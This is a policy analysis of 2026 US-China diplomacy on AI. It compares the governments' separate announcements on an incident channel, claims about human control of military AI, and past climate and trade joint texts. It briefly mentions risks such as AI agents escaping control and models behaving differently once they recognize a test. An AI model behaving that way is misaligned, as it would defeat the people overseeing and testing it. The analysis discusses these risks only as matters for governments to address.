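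Xi's remarks before either text appeared are better evidence. On 24 September he told Trump at the White House that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and exchange views on the technology's risks and benefits. *白宫：中美两国元首同意将相关新兴技术称为“超级智能”，而非“人工智能”* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the American fact sheet by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, records those remarks. So Xi was already using the purpose clause more than a day before the White House published it. Even Xinhua's loose first bulletin has the same elements in the same order: the dialogue, its purpose, the November date and the channel. Officials had very likely agreed on the substance before Xi left Washington, and probably on most of the wording too.

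#### "By" November or "in" November

In English, a session held during November would satisfy both the American and Chinese versions. Yonhap, the South Korean news agency, took the American phrase to mean the Shenzhen summit, in a story carried in Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). But Sputnik translated "by November 2026" into a Chinese phrase that means "before November," which would contradict Beijing's own date.

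There is no sign that the two governments disagreed about the timing. More likely, each side's drafters wrote up an agreed point in their own way, without comparing the prepositions they used. For a joint text, officials would have had to choose one preposition and would normally have checked it in both languages.

#### Did both leaders adopt "super intelligence"?

The White House announced that Xi had agreed to the new term. None of the eight Chinese items mentions an agreement about terminology, though there should be some trace of one if he had agreed. Xi used the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence throughout his remarks of 24 September. The Chinese account attributes the same term to Trump, who had spent the month promoting the new one.

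Chinese usage did not change after the visit either. A Chinese spokesperson still called it an inter-governmental dialogue on AI in Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), dated 29 September. The Chinese readout from Shenzhen in November uses "artificial intelligence (AI)".

These texts do not support the claim that Xi adopted the term. He may simply not have objected when Trump explained the new name, or the two may have agreed that each government would use its own term. Beijing does not seem to have denied the American statement, but it had little reason to correct its host over a name the day after a state visit.

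The name could still cause trouble in a joint text. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, while the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI. A channel for "SI incidents" could therefore cover any serious failure of an AI model or only failures of the most powerful systems. On 29 September Trump signed an executive order to replace "AI" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order would have made it harder for American officials to accept "AI" in a shared document.

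#### What neither text settles

Neither government defined an incident. Berkowitz noted that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Seven weeks later, the public statements still did not identify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The texts probably match so well partly because they contain so little and the governments have not yet had to agree on what the channel is for.

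Each side then added its own interpretation. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", Stan reported. Chinese officials made the promise to prevent misuse of AI firmer as they repeated it. Xi had suggested in the talks that the two countries could guard against misuse together. When Wang Yi later summed up the visit, he described this as an agreement between the presidents, although it was not on the official list.

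Beijing ended its list, after the eight numbered results, by saying that the two militaries would conclude a memorandum of understanding on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Such a memorandum is normally a single text that both sides accept. So the two governments were planning a shared document for military crises, which they have been discussing for much longer, but announced a channel for AI incidents with no underlying document.

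### Shenzhen, November: three accounts of one conversation

According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a report that ChinaTechNews.com republished, Treasury Secretary Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York on 10 November that the next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on "keeping human judgment firmly in command".

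Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during the APEC summit. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described a warm meeting that left the dispute over AI chips unresolved. Accounts of what they agreed about AI came from three places.

The first text is press coverage from the day itself. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, but did not explain what these were. Trump said the two had discussed superintelligence with great interest, but had not gone into a definition. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump also spoke out against global regulation of AI that day. The guardrails were therefore presumably not meant as international rules.

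The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), has one sentence on AI, which it attributes only to Xi. He called for the two countries to coordinate more closely against AI's safety risks and to make sure that the technology "always remains under human control". Elsewhere the readout records a joint decision to draw up an action plan for the relationship, so the drafters were distinguishing between what Xi wanted and what both sides had accepted. The readout does not mention guardrails, military AI, the dialogue or the incident channel, and it does not repeat the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons.

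Bessent gave the third account in a CNBC interview on 20 November, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Treasury secretary said it was very important that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". Later in the interview, he worded the promise as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

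The first of those two sentences covers every military decision in which AI plays a part, down to an automated defense system choosing which incoming drone to shoot at. The second covers only the launch of major operations, which no military is likely to hand to a machine soon. Both require only that humans be "involved", whereas the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons requires them to keep control.

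#### How much weight can Bessent's claim bear?

There are reasons to take the claim seriously. Bessent had just come back from the meeting. The claim fits the 10 November speech and is compatible with what Xi said about human control. China had also accepted a narrower version of the idea when it agreed to the sentence on nuclear weapons.

But that sentence took more than a year to negotiate, and both governments then published it. A promise covering all major military operations would be far broader, and it would be odd for the Chinese government to accept it and publish nothing. Bessent was also presenting the agreement as one of the trip's main achievements. One simple explanation is that Xi spoke in general terms about human control, Trump agreed, and Bessent later described the exchange in military terms.

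The White House does not seem to have published a fact sheet after the Shenzhen meeting, which would have shown what it believed it had agreed. This may have been planned, since officials had told reporters before the trip not to expect agreements from the Board of Trade, and trade results fill most of the administration's fact sheets on China. On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work.

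Based on the public accounts, the presidents probably discussed human control of AI when they met in Shenzhen, and neither is likely to have objected to the principle. The accounts do not show that Beijing accepts a commitment on military AI beyond nuclear weapons. Someone preparing talks could reasonably use Bessent's sentence as an American opening draft and ask Chinese officials whether they recognize it. Citing it as settled would be risky, because the Chinese side has published nothing that would stop it from disagreeing.

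### The same day, one text in three names

On 19 November, Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin of Russia put their names to a common text, which the White House released that day as the *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). It opens by naming the three leaders as its authors, which none of the American or Chinese documents on AI does.

The declaration's opening calls Xi "State Chairman", a literal translation of his Chinese title, while the White House's own fact sheets call him President Xi. Such wording usually comes from a negotiated draft or another government's version, which suggests that the American press office did not write the opening alone.

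The declaration is about peace, and neither its title nor its opening refers to AI. It also doesn't seem to be the source of the claim about military decisions. If it had contained a clause on keeping humans involved, Treasury Secretary Bessent could have cited a text with Xi's name on it the next day, but in the Reuters report he cites only what the presidents agreed in their meeting. That evidence is indirect, so the full declaration is worth checking for any clause on weapons or human control before anyone says Shenzhen produced no joint language on the subject.

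The declaration suggests that Trump and Xi, or their staffs, still issue joint statements when they want to. This makes a general unwillingness to issue them a less likely explanation for the lack of one on AI. The difference must be due to something about AI, about a text with only two signatories, or about the time available.

The number of signatories could matter. If Beijing avoided a joint text in 2024 so as not to stand apart from Moscow, Putin's name on the declaration removes that problem. A statement on AI and nuclear weapons might then be easier to get from three governments than from two, provided that Russia dropped its earlier opposition to such language. But the declaration is only modest evidence that these leaders would sign something on AI, because a general statement in favor of peace commits them to less than a specific promise would.

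### Did the November round take place?

Outsiders could easily check only one part of the September announcements, the date of the next exchange. On 17 November EconoTimes still described the talks as due. By early December neither government was known to have announced that they had happened.

One sentence from Xi and a few remarks from Trump in Shenzhen probably do not amount to the expert exchange that Bessent had described nine days earlier. The Chinese readout does not call the presidents' meeting a session of the AI dialogue, and no account of it mentions the testing of models. Yonhap, however, had read the September text to mean that the presidents' own conversation would be the exchange, and The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) summarized Bessent's speech as describing a "Shenzhen dialogue" that would share testing methods.

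Officials may instead have met without announcing it, either around the summit or later in the month. Trade negotiators often do this, and Bessent was in Shenzhen. The session may also have been postponed. The public evidence doesn't show which of these happened, though a quiet meeting seems somewhat less likely because both governments had readily publicized the session in New York.

The uncertainty comes partly from the form of the September result, which was two separate announcements. Neither specified which officials would attend, where they would meet or what the agenda would be, and neither government promised to report afterwards. If the round were delayed, either government could say it had meant the conversation in Shenzhen without contradicting its own announcement.

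Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where Reuters expected them to settle the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce. A fact sheet or Chinese list from Miami would settle whether the session took place if it gave either the date it was held or a new date for it. The action plan that the two sides agreed to draw up in Shenzhen could become one shared document with a passage on AI, or two plans with the same title.

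## Who negotiates, with what mandate and for how long

Negotiators can produce a joint statement only if each side has permission to accept the other's wording. Before a round of talks, the first thing to check is therefore whether both delegations have that permission for AI and have had time to agree on a text. Climate change offers the best test, because the two governments have repeatedly signed joint texts on it.

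### Four climate texts

Four of the joint climate texts show how much work went into them and what each country put in.

| Text | Negotiators | Preparation | American targets | Chinese targets | Approaching UN date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint announcement, 12 November 2014 | Todd Stern and John Podesta; Xie Zhenhua | About nine months | Emissions 26–28% below 2005 by 2025 | Carbon dioxide emissions to peak around 2030; about 20% of energy from non-fossil sources by then | National targets due from early 2015 |
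| Leaders' statement, 25 September 2015 | Stern; Xie | Ten months after the first text | Power-sector carbon dioxide 32% below 2005 by 2030; $3 billion for the Green Climate Fund | Emissions per unit of output 60–65% below 2005 by 2030; a national carbon market from 2017 | Paris conference, two months later |
| Glasgow declaration, 10 November 2021 | John Kerry; Xie | About ten months | Carbon-free electricity by 2035 | Coal use to be phased down in 2026–30; a national methane plan | Glasgow conference, in its last days |
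| Sunnylands statement, 14 November 2023 | Kerry; Xie | About four months, on top of earlier work | At least five large carbon capture projects by 2030; a 2035 target covering all greenhouse gases | The same | Dubai conference, 16 days later |

The New York Times reported in 2014 that officials had worked quietly on the first text for nine months, and that President Obama had written to Xi to propose a joint approach. Their work built on a climate working group that the two governments had set up in April 2013.

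The negotiators also had authority at home. Stern was the State Department's climate envoy, and Podesta oversaw climate policy from the White House. Xie was a vice chairman of the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning agency that then ran China's climate policy. Whoever offered a target was therefore close to the officials who would have to meet it.

The 2014 US-China climate announcement put two national pledges in one document, in separate sentences. Each government "intends" to reach its own target and promises "best efforts" to do better. The United States pledged to cut its total emissions, while China pledged only that its carbon dioxide emissions would stop rising. Neither pledge depended on the other country keeping its own.

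In substance, the two presidents signed a pair of parallel national measures, and each government could have published its own alone. Publishing them together put each president's name on a document that also contained the other's target, and showed other governments preparing for the Paris conference that the two largest emitters were acting at the same time.

The second text, the September statement, was easier to negotiate because much of it repeated numbers that were already public. China had sent the UN its target for emissions per unit of output in June 2015. The carbon market and a Chinese promise of 20 billion yuan to help poorer countries were newer.

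Under Biden, Kerry was special presidential envoy and sat on the National Security Council, and Beijing brought Xie back as its special envoy. The negotiators say they met about thirty times in 2021, mostly online. Their two texts contain fewer numerical national targets than the Obama-era texts and more joint work, including a working group on climate action in the 2020s.

### Was it the envoys or the deadline?

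In the climate talks, the leaders also wanted an agreement, and a UN timetable put pressure on them to reach one. Either factor could explain the joint texts, even if the envoys made no difference.

In November 2023, the two governments released the Sunnylands statement, a joint text on climate, the day before Biden and Xi met at Woodside and announced AI talks in separate readouts. The presidents and the general state of relations were the same, so a dislike of joint texts, or of signing anything with the other side, can't explain why climate got a joint statement and AI did not. Unlike AI, climate had envoys who had bargained with each other for years and a UN conference about to open.

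It is harder to separate the effect of the envoys from that of the deadline. Kerry and Xie also met in Tianjin in September 2021 and in Beijing in July 2023, and neither visit produced a joint statement. They had the same mandates that November in both years, when they did produce one. By then a conference was close, but they had also had more time to draft, two months in 2021 and four in 2023. An empowered envoy with time to negotiate is evidently not enough to produce a joint statement.

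Besides setting a deadline, the UN asked every government to publish a national climate target before the Paris conference, so Washington and Beijing each needed a number whether or not they talked to each other. That left their envoys to make the two targets look respectable together. Nothing comparable obliges a government to publish a target for AI safety. A presidential summit also sets a deadline, but the two governments only need to have something to announce by then.

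Trade talks have produced a joint statement quickly. The May 2025 statement on tariffs followed two days of talks in Geneva between Treasury Secretary Bessent, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Vice Premier He Lifeng. But tariffs are percentages, which both sides measure the same way, and the two governments could change them by order. The negotiators needed no new institution or vocabulary. The time needed to agree on a text probably depends on how much each government still has to settle at home, and both still have a great deal to settle on AI.

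The Geneva statement also named He, Bessent and Greer as the people who would continue the talks. Bessent and He therefore lead a channel that has issued a joint text and now has AI on its agenda. They are senior enough to sign a text on AI if they want one.

### How long the AI team had

In May 2026 Bessent said that meetings on AI could begin within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to begin. In late July the agenda, the location and most of the participants were still undecided, according to *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. One source expected Chinese officials to deliberate for another month before choosing which ministries would take part. On that schedule, the Chinese team had at most about four weeks together before it flew to New York.

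Even the date was uncertain. In early September, two sources told Reuters that a dialogue was planned for the middle of the month, but a White House official said no AI-related meeting was planned for then, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). The session took place on Sunday 20 September. That day's talks covered both trade and AI and lasted around eight hours, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026), an AFP story. The White House published its fact sheet five days later.

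A person involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been very tight, so the two governments planned to take up specific problems in November. 华尔街见闻's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* reports the remarks. The source is anonymous and may have cited lack of time to avoid discussing a disagreement. But the explanation fits the known dates and the September announcements, which left all the details of the incident channel open.

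### What the trade channel offers, and what it lacks

The AI dialogue grew out of the trade talks, which Trump had authorized Bessent to lead. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the most detailed study of the agencies involved, describes the Treasury as close to the president but not traditionally a major player on AI. In May, however, Bessent said the department was working with the 11 largest American banks to patch weaknesses that new AI models could exploit, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*.

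The channel's main advantage is that Bessent and He can each take a question to their president. A source told AFP that the two also spoke one-on-one in New York. The Geneva dialogue of 2024 had no backers with that access and did not continue after the change of US administration. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a panel there in October that it matters to have a "green light from the top in China" (China Daily, *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue*, 2026).

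Trade talks precede presidential meetings, and the presidents planned several meetings for 2026, so AI regularly comes before people who can make decisions. The summit schedule is only a partial substitute for the UN climate conferences because it sets a date without making either government prepare a national commitment.

Negotiating AI alongside trade leaves less attention for AI. In New York the negotiators also had to cover tariff cuts, rare earths, Chinese farm purchases and perhaps Iran. Mueller (2026), in *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*, reported that they discussed how to "operationalize" the Board of Trade. Xinhua's readout, which China Daily carried, described the trade agenda at some length but included only one short sentence on AI. AI is not due to move to a separate channel soon. Global Times reported that the Chinese Commerce Ministry promised to stay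 in close contact on follow-up work through the same economic and trade mechanism.

Mixing AI and tariffs in the same talks also tempts negotiators to trade concessions on one for concessions on the other. Beijing, for example, may hold back cooperation on AI until it sees movement on tariffs. Asked about the planned AI talks in July, Bessent complained that American officials were finding "watermarks" of American language models in Chinese ones, and called this unacceptable. Someone who has to press that complaint and negotiate tariffs may find it hard to build the trust needed for talks about AI accidents.

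A separate channel would not have removed that risk. Foreign Minister Wang Yi warned Kerry in 2021 that climate cooperation could not remain an "oasis" in a desert of bad relations, and in August 2022 China suspended climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. But the climate envoys did have a subject to themselves and staff who worked on it between meetings.

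### Who was in the room

Every official AFP and Xinhua named as attending the New York session works on trade or finance. Besides Bessent, Greer and He, AFP mentioned Li Chenggang, whom Beijing had just promoted to international trade representative. Other experts may well have attended, and AFP expected working-level meetings to continue the next day. The table compares the named delegations with the bodies that Asia Society considers relevant.

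| Function | United States | China | Officials named in New York? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | Treasury; Trade Representative | Vice Premier He Lifeng; Commerce Ministry | Yes |
| Testing advanced models | Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI); National Nuclear Security Administration | Shanghai AI Laboratory and other research institutes | No |
| Cybersecurity and intelligence | National Security Agency; National Cyber Director | Cyberspace Administration; ministries of public and state security | No |
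| Diplomacy and arms control | State Department | Foreign Ministry | No |
| Military use | Defense Department | People's Liberation Army | No |

The absence of defense officials matters because Bessent said after Shenzhen, as AsiaOne reported, that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. A Treasury secretary does not write military doctrine, and China manages its military work on AI separately, outside He Lifeng's responsibilities. Defense officials from both countries would need to draft or at least approve a joint text on the subject, and neither government has said that any took part.

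The talks lack technical officials, but adding more would only partly solve the problem. Asia Society argues that both governments have an "expertise-authority gap", meaning that the people who know how to test advanced models are not the people who can commit their governments.

On the American side, CAISI, part of the Commerce Department, has the most experience testing AI models. The leading American developers voluntarily let it evaluate their models, but it cannot block a release. It is also politically weak. In April 2026 the White House pushed out its new head after four days, and in June officials reportedly told it to pause publication of its evaluations. An executive order that month encouraged, but did not require, developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before release. At that point an American negotiator could hardly have promised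 Beijing that every powerful model would be tested before release.

China has no single official or agency in charge of AI either. He Lifeng is responsible for finance, domestic commerce and trade with the United States. Another vice premier, Ding Xuexiang, oversees science and technology policy, and the internet regulator answers to a party commission in which Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff, has a leading role. The Foreign Ministry and the Commerce Ministry can take part in talks, but Asia Society doubts that either can get the security, military and planning agencies to comply. He Lifeng would need several other powerful officials to carry out any promise he made on reporting AI accidents.

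Bessent cannot deliver much of what Beijing wants. Reuters reported in July that China's priorities were the American model Mythos (which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability), how Washington would control future releases, and possible restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. When CNBC asked Bessent about approvals of advanced chip sales, he said the Commerce Department would make those decisions.

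In 2014, by contrast, Xie's own agency ran climate policy. The climate envoys had technical staff and domestic authority close together. Asia Society's account suggests that an AI round of the same length would produce less, because part of the time would go to deciding which agency may speak.

### Proposals for the dialogue's design

Asia Society expects the process to take at least one to two years. Expert bodies would compare tests under the supervision of senior officials, alongside narrow confidence-building measures on risks both sides already recognize, such as cyberattacks and biological misuse. Asia Society wants CAISI on the American team. It would see the inclusion of Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, on the Chinese team as a sign of how seriously Beijing takes the technical side. If that timetable is right, a detailed joint text was never likely in 2026.

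One of Reuters' sources said in July that Beijing wanted technical rather than political discussions. This was a change from 2024, when diplomats led the Chinese delegation. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* compares the earlier approach to past climate dialogues, which Beijing had used partly to stabilize the wider relationship. Placing the new dialogue under trade negotiators does not fit that preference very well, unless technical staff do most of the work between sessions.

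The Brookings panelists had modest expectations. Chan proposed starting with "selective sharing" of limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and leaving detailed disclosure rules for later. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment thought technical exchanges, for example on how to test systems that behave differently once they recognize a test, could improve safety without binding limits. James Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, rejected arms control as a model for now and suggested standards, principles and guidelines.

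These proposals can all begin without a joint communiqué. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials gave another reason to value the talks: they offer Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. A government that comes mainly to learn has little reason to spend time on a shared text. Chan and Sheehan hoped the November round would make the dialogue regular and find some way to communicate about cross-border incidents.

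The agenda that Yuyuan Tantian described for November was more demanding. It had three parts:

1. Officials would discuss how to classify and grade AI risks, including what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control.
2. They would settle which incidents each side must report, how quickly, with what information, and what follows if one side fails to report.
3. They would place AI governance in a wider framework in which more countries have a voice.

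The American list overlapped with the first two Chinese items. 星島日報's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026) reported that Bessent had said in September that the November meeting would deal with AI's potential risks and with communication about incidents. He said the aim was a common view of the main dangers, such as AI agents that escape control. The third Chinese item was much less welcome in Washington, where officials were warning against any drift toward global governance.

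Experts outside government had already worked on the first item. In November 2025, more than thirty Chinese and American participants met in Dubai for the thirteenth round of an unofficial dialogue on AI and security. They discussed a framework for ranking risks and compared what each side means by "loss of control", according to *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published by CISS, a research center at Tsinghua University. They could not bind either government, but officials short of time could borrow their definitions.

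By mid-November 2026 the governments had not publicly explained how the incident channel would work in practice. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as cited by EconoTimes, that the two countries still lacked shared criteria for when an incident warrants a warning and a common understanding of how to respond to one. Without them, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. The channel would also need staff who can judge a report from the other side at short notice, which trade negotiators cannot do.

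Before the next round, a forecaster can check who is on the two delegation lists. If they include CAISI and the Cyberspace Administration, and officials from both agencies have met between the ministers' sessions, the two sides may be drafting a shared definition of an incident. If the lists again contain only trade officials, the safer forecast is another pair of short announcements.

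## Which subjects both governments can sign

Even negotiators with authority and time will struggle to agree on a joint text if the subject is unsuitable. Four rules of thumb, drawn from past texts on trade, climate and AI, can help identify suitable subjects before talks begin. A joint text is harder to reach on a subject that fails one of these tests, but still possible.

1. Do both sides give something of the same kind? The amounts can differ, as the 2014 climate targets did.
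2. Can each side see whether the other complies?
3. Can the subject stay apart from American export controls on AI chips, which Beijing wants relaxed?
4. Have both governments already accepted some wording on it?

### Trade in 2025: two forms within six months

Trade is a good place to try the tests, because the same governments used both forms within six months.

The first text, the White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Geneva* (2025), dates from 12 May 2025 and gives the two countries nearly identical obligations. By 14 May, each would suspend 24 percentage points of its additional tariff for 90 days, keep the remaining 10 points, and cancel the further increases it had made in April. According to The Washington Times (2025), Trade Representative Greer said the American rate would fall by 115 points, from 145% to 30%, and the Chinese rate by the same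 amount, to 10%. Each side therefore suspended 24 of those points and cancelled 91. The American rate stayed higher because the deal left separate tariffs over fentanyl in place.

The Geneva text does well on most of the tests. Both sides agreed to cut tariffs, any importer could see whether customs had applied the cuts, and the text does not mention chips. The two governments had no recent joint wording on tariffs, but each could cite the other's numbered tariff orders, which made clear what each promise covered.

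China agreed to suspend or remove the "non-tariff countermeasures" it had taken since 2 April, a promise with no American counterpart, but the joint text does not list them. According to the law firm White & Case (2025), China's Commerce Ministry gave details in separate statements on 14 May. These suspended for 90 days the measures of 4 and 9 April under China's export control list and its "unreliable entity list", a blacklist of foreign companies.

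In August the governments reused the Geneva wording. The White House's *Joint Statement on U.S.-China Economic and Trade Meeting in Stockholm* (2025) suspended the same 24 points for another 90 days, and the Chinese half, which the American Presidency Project (2025) reproduces, again mirrors the American one. Having a text to copy must have made the drafting easier this time.

Less than three months later, the governments described the trade deal announced around the Busan summit in separate documents. The White House listed ten Chinese actions and four American ones. China's Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) called the results "joint arrangements" and presented most of the detail as three exchanges, each pairing an American step with a Chinese one.

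| Subject | White House | MOFCOM |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocal tariffs | US keeps its higher rates suspended until 10 November 2026 | US suspends the 24 percent for another year; China adjusts its own tariffs |
| Fentanyl tariffs | US removes 10 percentage points | US removes the "10-percent so-called 'fentanyl tariffs'" |
| Export blacklist | US suspends its rule on affiliates of listed companies for a year | The same |
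| Rare earths | China suspends its October 2025 controls and issues general licenses, a "de facto removal" of controls since 2023 | China suspends the October controls for a year; no mention of general licenses |
| Soybeans | China buys 12 million metric tons by the end of 2025, then 25 million a year through 2028 | "Expanding agricultural product trade", without figures |
| TikTok and investment | No mention | China will resolve TikTok issues; US made "positive commitments" on investment |

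The two governments' accounts are closest where both sides gave up something similar, such as a tariff or a port fee, and furthest apart where China promised purchases or licenses. This is probably because a joint text would have put a long list of Chinese concessions next to a short American one, in both governments' names. The White House wanted to publicize the Chinese concessions, while Beijing preferred to describe an exchange between equals. Difficulty in checking China's promises doesn't explain the gap, at least for soybeans, because trade statistics show how many arrive.

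The tariff clauses alone could probably have made a third joint statement, but they went into a larger package that each government announced separately. Negotiators who want a joint text on AI may do better to limit it to the one or two items both governments can sign and leave the rest for the separate fact sheets.

The "phase one" agreement of January 2020 exchanged large Chinese purchases for limited tariff relief, and both governments still signed it, after well over a year of bargaining. A joint text is therefore possible when the two sides offer different kinds of concessions, but it takes longer. Ministers negotiated the Geneva and Stockholm statements, whereas the presidents made the Busan deal, and presidents had long since stopped issuing joint statements on single subjects. That practice could also partly explain why Busan produced no joint statement, although the ministers' own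 talks in Kuala Lumpur just before Busan didn't produce one either.

### What each government refuses to sign on AI

Declarations open to many countries give further evidence of what each government will accept on AI.

| Declaration | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, military AI | February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Bletchley, AI safety | November 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
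| Seoul, military AI | September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not |
| Paris, civilian AI | February 2025 | Did not | Endorsed |
| A Coruña, military AI | February 2026 | Did not | Did not |
| New Delhi, AI's impact | February 2026 | Endorsed | Endorsed |

The Bletchley Declaration came from a summit Britain hosted. It warned that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and called for cooperation, but required no specific action from anyone who endorsed it.

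China's best-known refusal came in Seoul, at the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Klare and Liang (2024), in *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*, report that 61 countries signed the summit's "blueprint for action" and 30, including China, did not. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning gave no reason. According to GZERO Media (2024), the blueprint called for states to keep human control and involvement "for all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. Two months later in Lima, Xi accepted a narrower promise to keep human control over the decision to use them.

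The nuclear clause can't be the whole explanation. *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from the Singapore school of international studies RSIS, points out that the A Coruña text left nuclear weapons out, and China declined that one too. The word "responsible" didn't necessarily prevent China from signing either, because RSIS records that China endorsed the first REAIM text in The Hague. (A Reuters report in Dawn, *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), says China endorsed neither earlier text, apparently because it conflates the two summits.) China may have become more reluctant as the texts moved from general principles to concrete steps.

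The American refusals began after Trump returned to office. In Paris, 61 countries and regional blocs signed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*. The text itself, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covered only civilian uses. The United States and Britain did not sign, and neither immediately explained why, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). Vice President JD Vance strongly hinted at the American reason when he warned the summit about "excessive regulation" (DW, 2025). Britain's spokesperson instead said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance".

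The United States gave fuller reasons that October, when it voted against a UN resolution on military AI that it had previously supported. According to Just Security, the United States objected to "a global governance regime" with centralized control over the technology and over American "warfighters". It also argued that the UN should not decide AI's future and would stifle innovation.

A Coruña was the first REAIM summit whose outcome document neither the United States nor China endorsed. Of the 85 countries attending, 35 signed on the day, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now lists 45. The text was mild. REAIM (2026) opens by recognizing that military AI "can and should contribute to international peace and security", and its call for states to share information on national oversight applies only where sharing is consistent with national security. But it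 affirms human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourages clear chains of command. Yasmin Afina of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, who advised on the process, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies.

Neither government seems to have explained in detail why it did not join the military AI declaration. The October vote probably explains Washington's decision. Li Chijiang, who led the Chinese delegation, promoted China's own concept of "human-centered military artificial intelligence" and urged all countries to be prudent, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

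Just over two weeks later, both governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration. Fortune (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organizations had endorsed it, and Vikaspedia (2026) later put the number at 91. The declaration contained no concrete commitments, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), but it included respect for national sovereignty, which met one of the objections the Americans had raised at the UN.

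Since 2025, the only AI text both governments have signed is a broad one with no specific commitments. They may be able to agree on more between themselves, because Washington objects mainly to global rules and institutions, and a two-country text on AI accidents need not create either. But a declaration with about ninety endorsers is easier to join, because a text with only two signatories draws attention to what each has conceded.

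### Applying the tests to five AI subjects

The table roughly scores the subjects most likely to come up in the next rounds. The entries are judgments, and those marked "mostly" are fairly uncertain.

| Subject | Same kind of concession? | Visible compliance? | Apart from chip controls? | Existing wording? | Most ambitious realistic form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Yes | The line, but not whether every incident is reported | Mostly | Yes, September 2026 | Short joint text |
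| Exchange of testing methods | Roughly | Partly | Mostly | Very little | Matching announcements, then a joint technical protocol |
| Misuse by non-state groups | Yes, at unequal cost | Partly, by testing public models | Mostly | Not in both governments' texts | Matching announcements |
| Human control of nuclear weapons | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, November 2024 | Short joint text |
| Human control of other military action | In principle | No | No | No | Separate statements |

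#### The incident channel

The incident channel is the strongest candidate for a joint text, because each side would take on the same duty and the September announcements already contain a sentence that the text could use. Either government could check that the channel works by using it. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, Bessent described the American proposal to reporters as a way of moving "from opaque to more transparency" and presented it as a means of communication, not a treaty.

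It is much harder to know whether the other side reports everything it should. A year without a message could mean that nothing happened or that the other side decided not to call. So the first joint text could cover only how the line works, as the 1963 hotline agreement between Washington and Moscow did, and leave the duty to report for later.

Chip controls could still complicate an agreement on reporting AI accidents, because a useful report might describe the computers that ran the model. If a Chinese company had obtained restricted American chips, a report describing them would be evidence for the US Commerce Department. Chinese officials would have good reason to want a promise that neither side will use incident reports to enforce export controls, and American officials would find that promise hard to give.

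#### Testing methods and other safety research

Sharing AI tests can reveal a good deal about the government that wrote them, even if the exchange looks fair. Questions that test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon have to contain some of the dangerous knowledge. A rival that sees the results also learns what the model can do.

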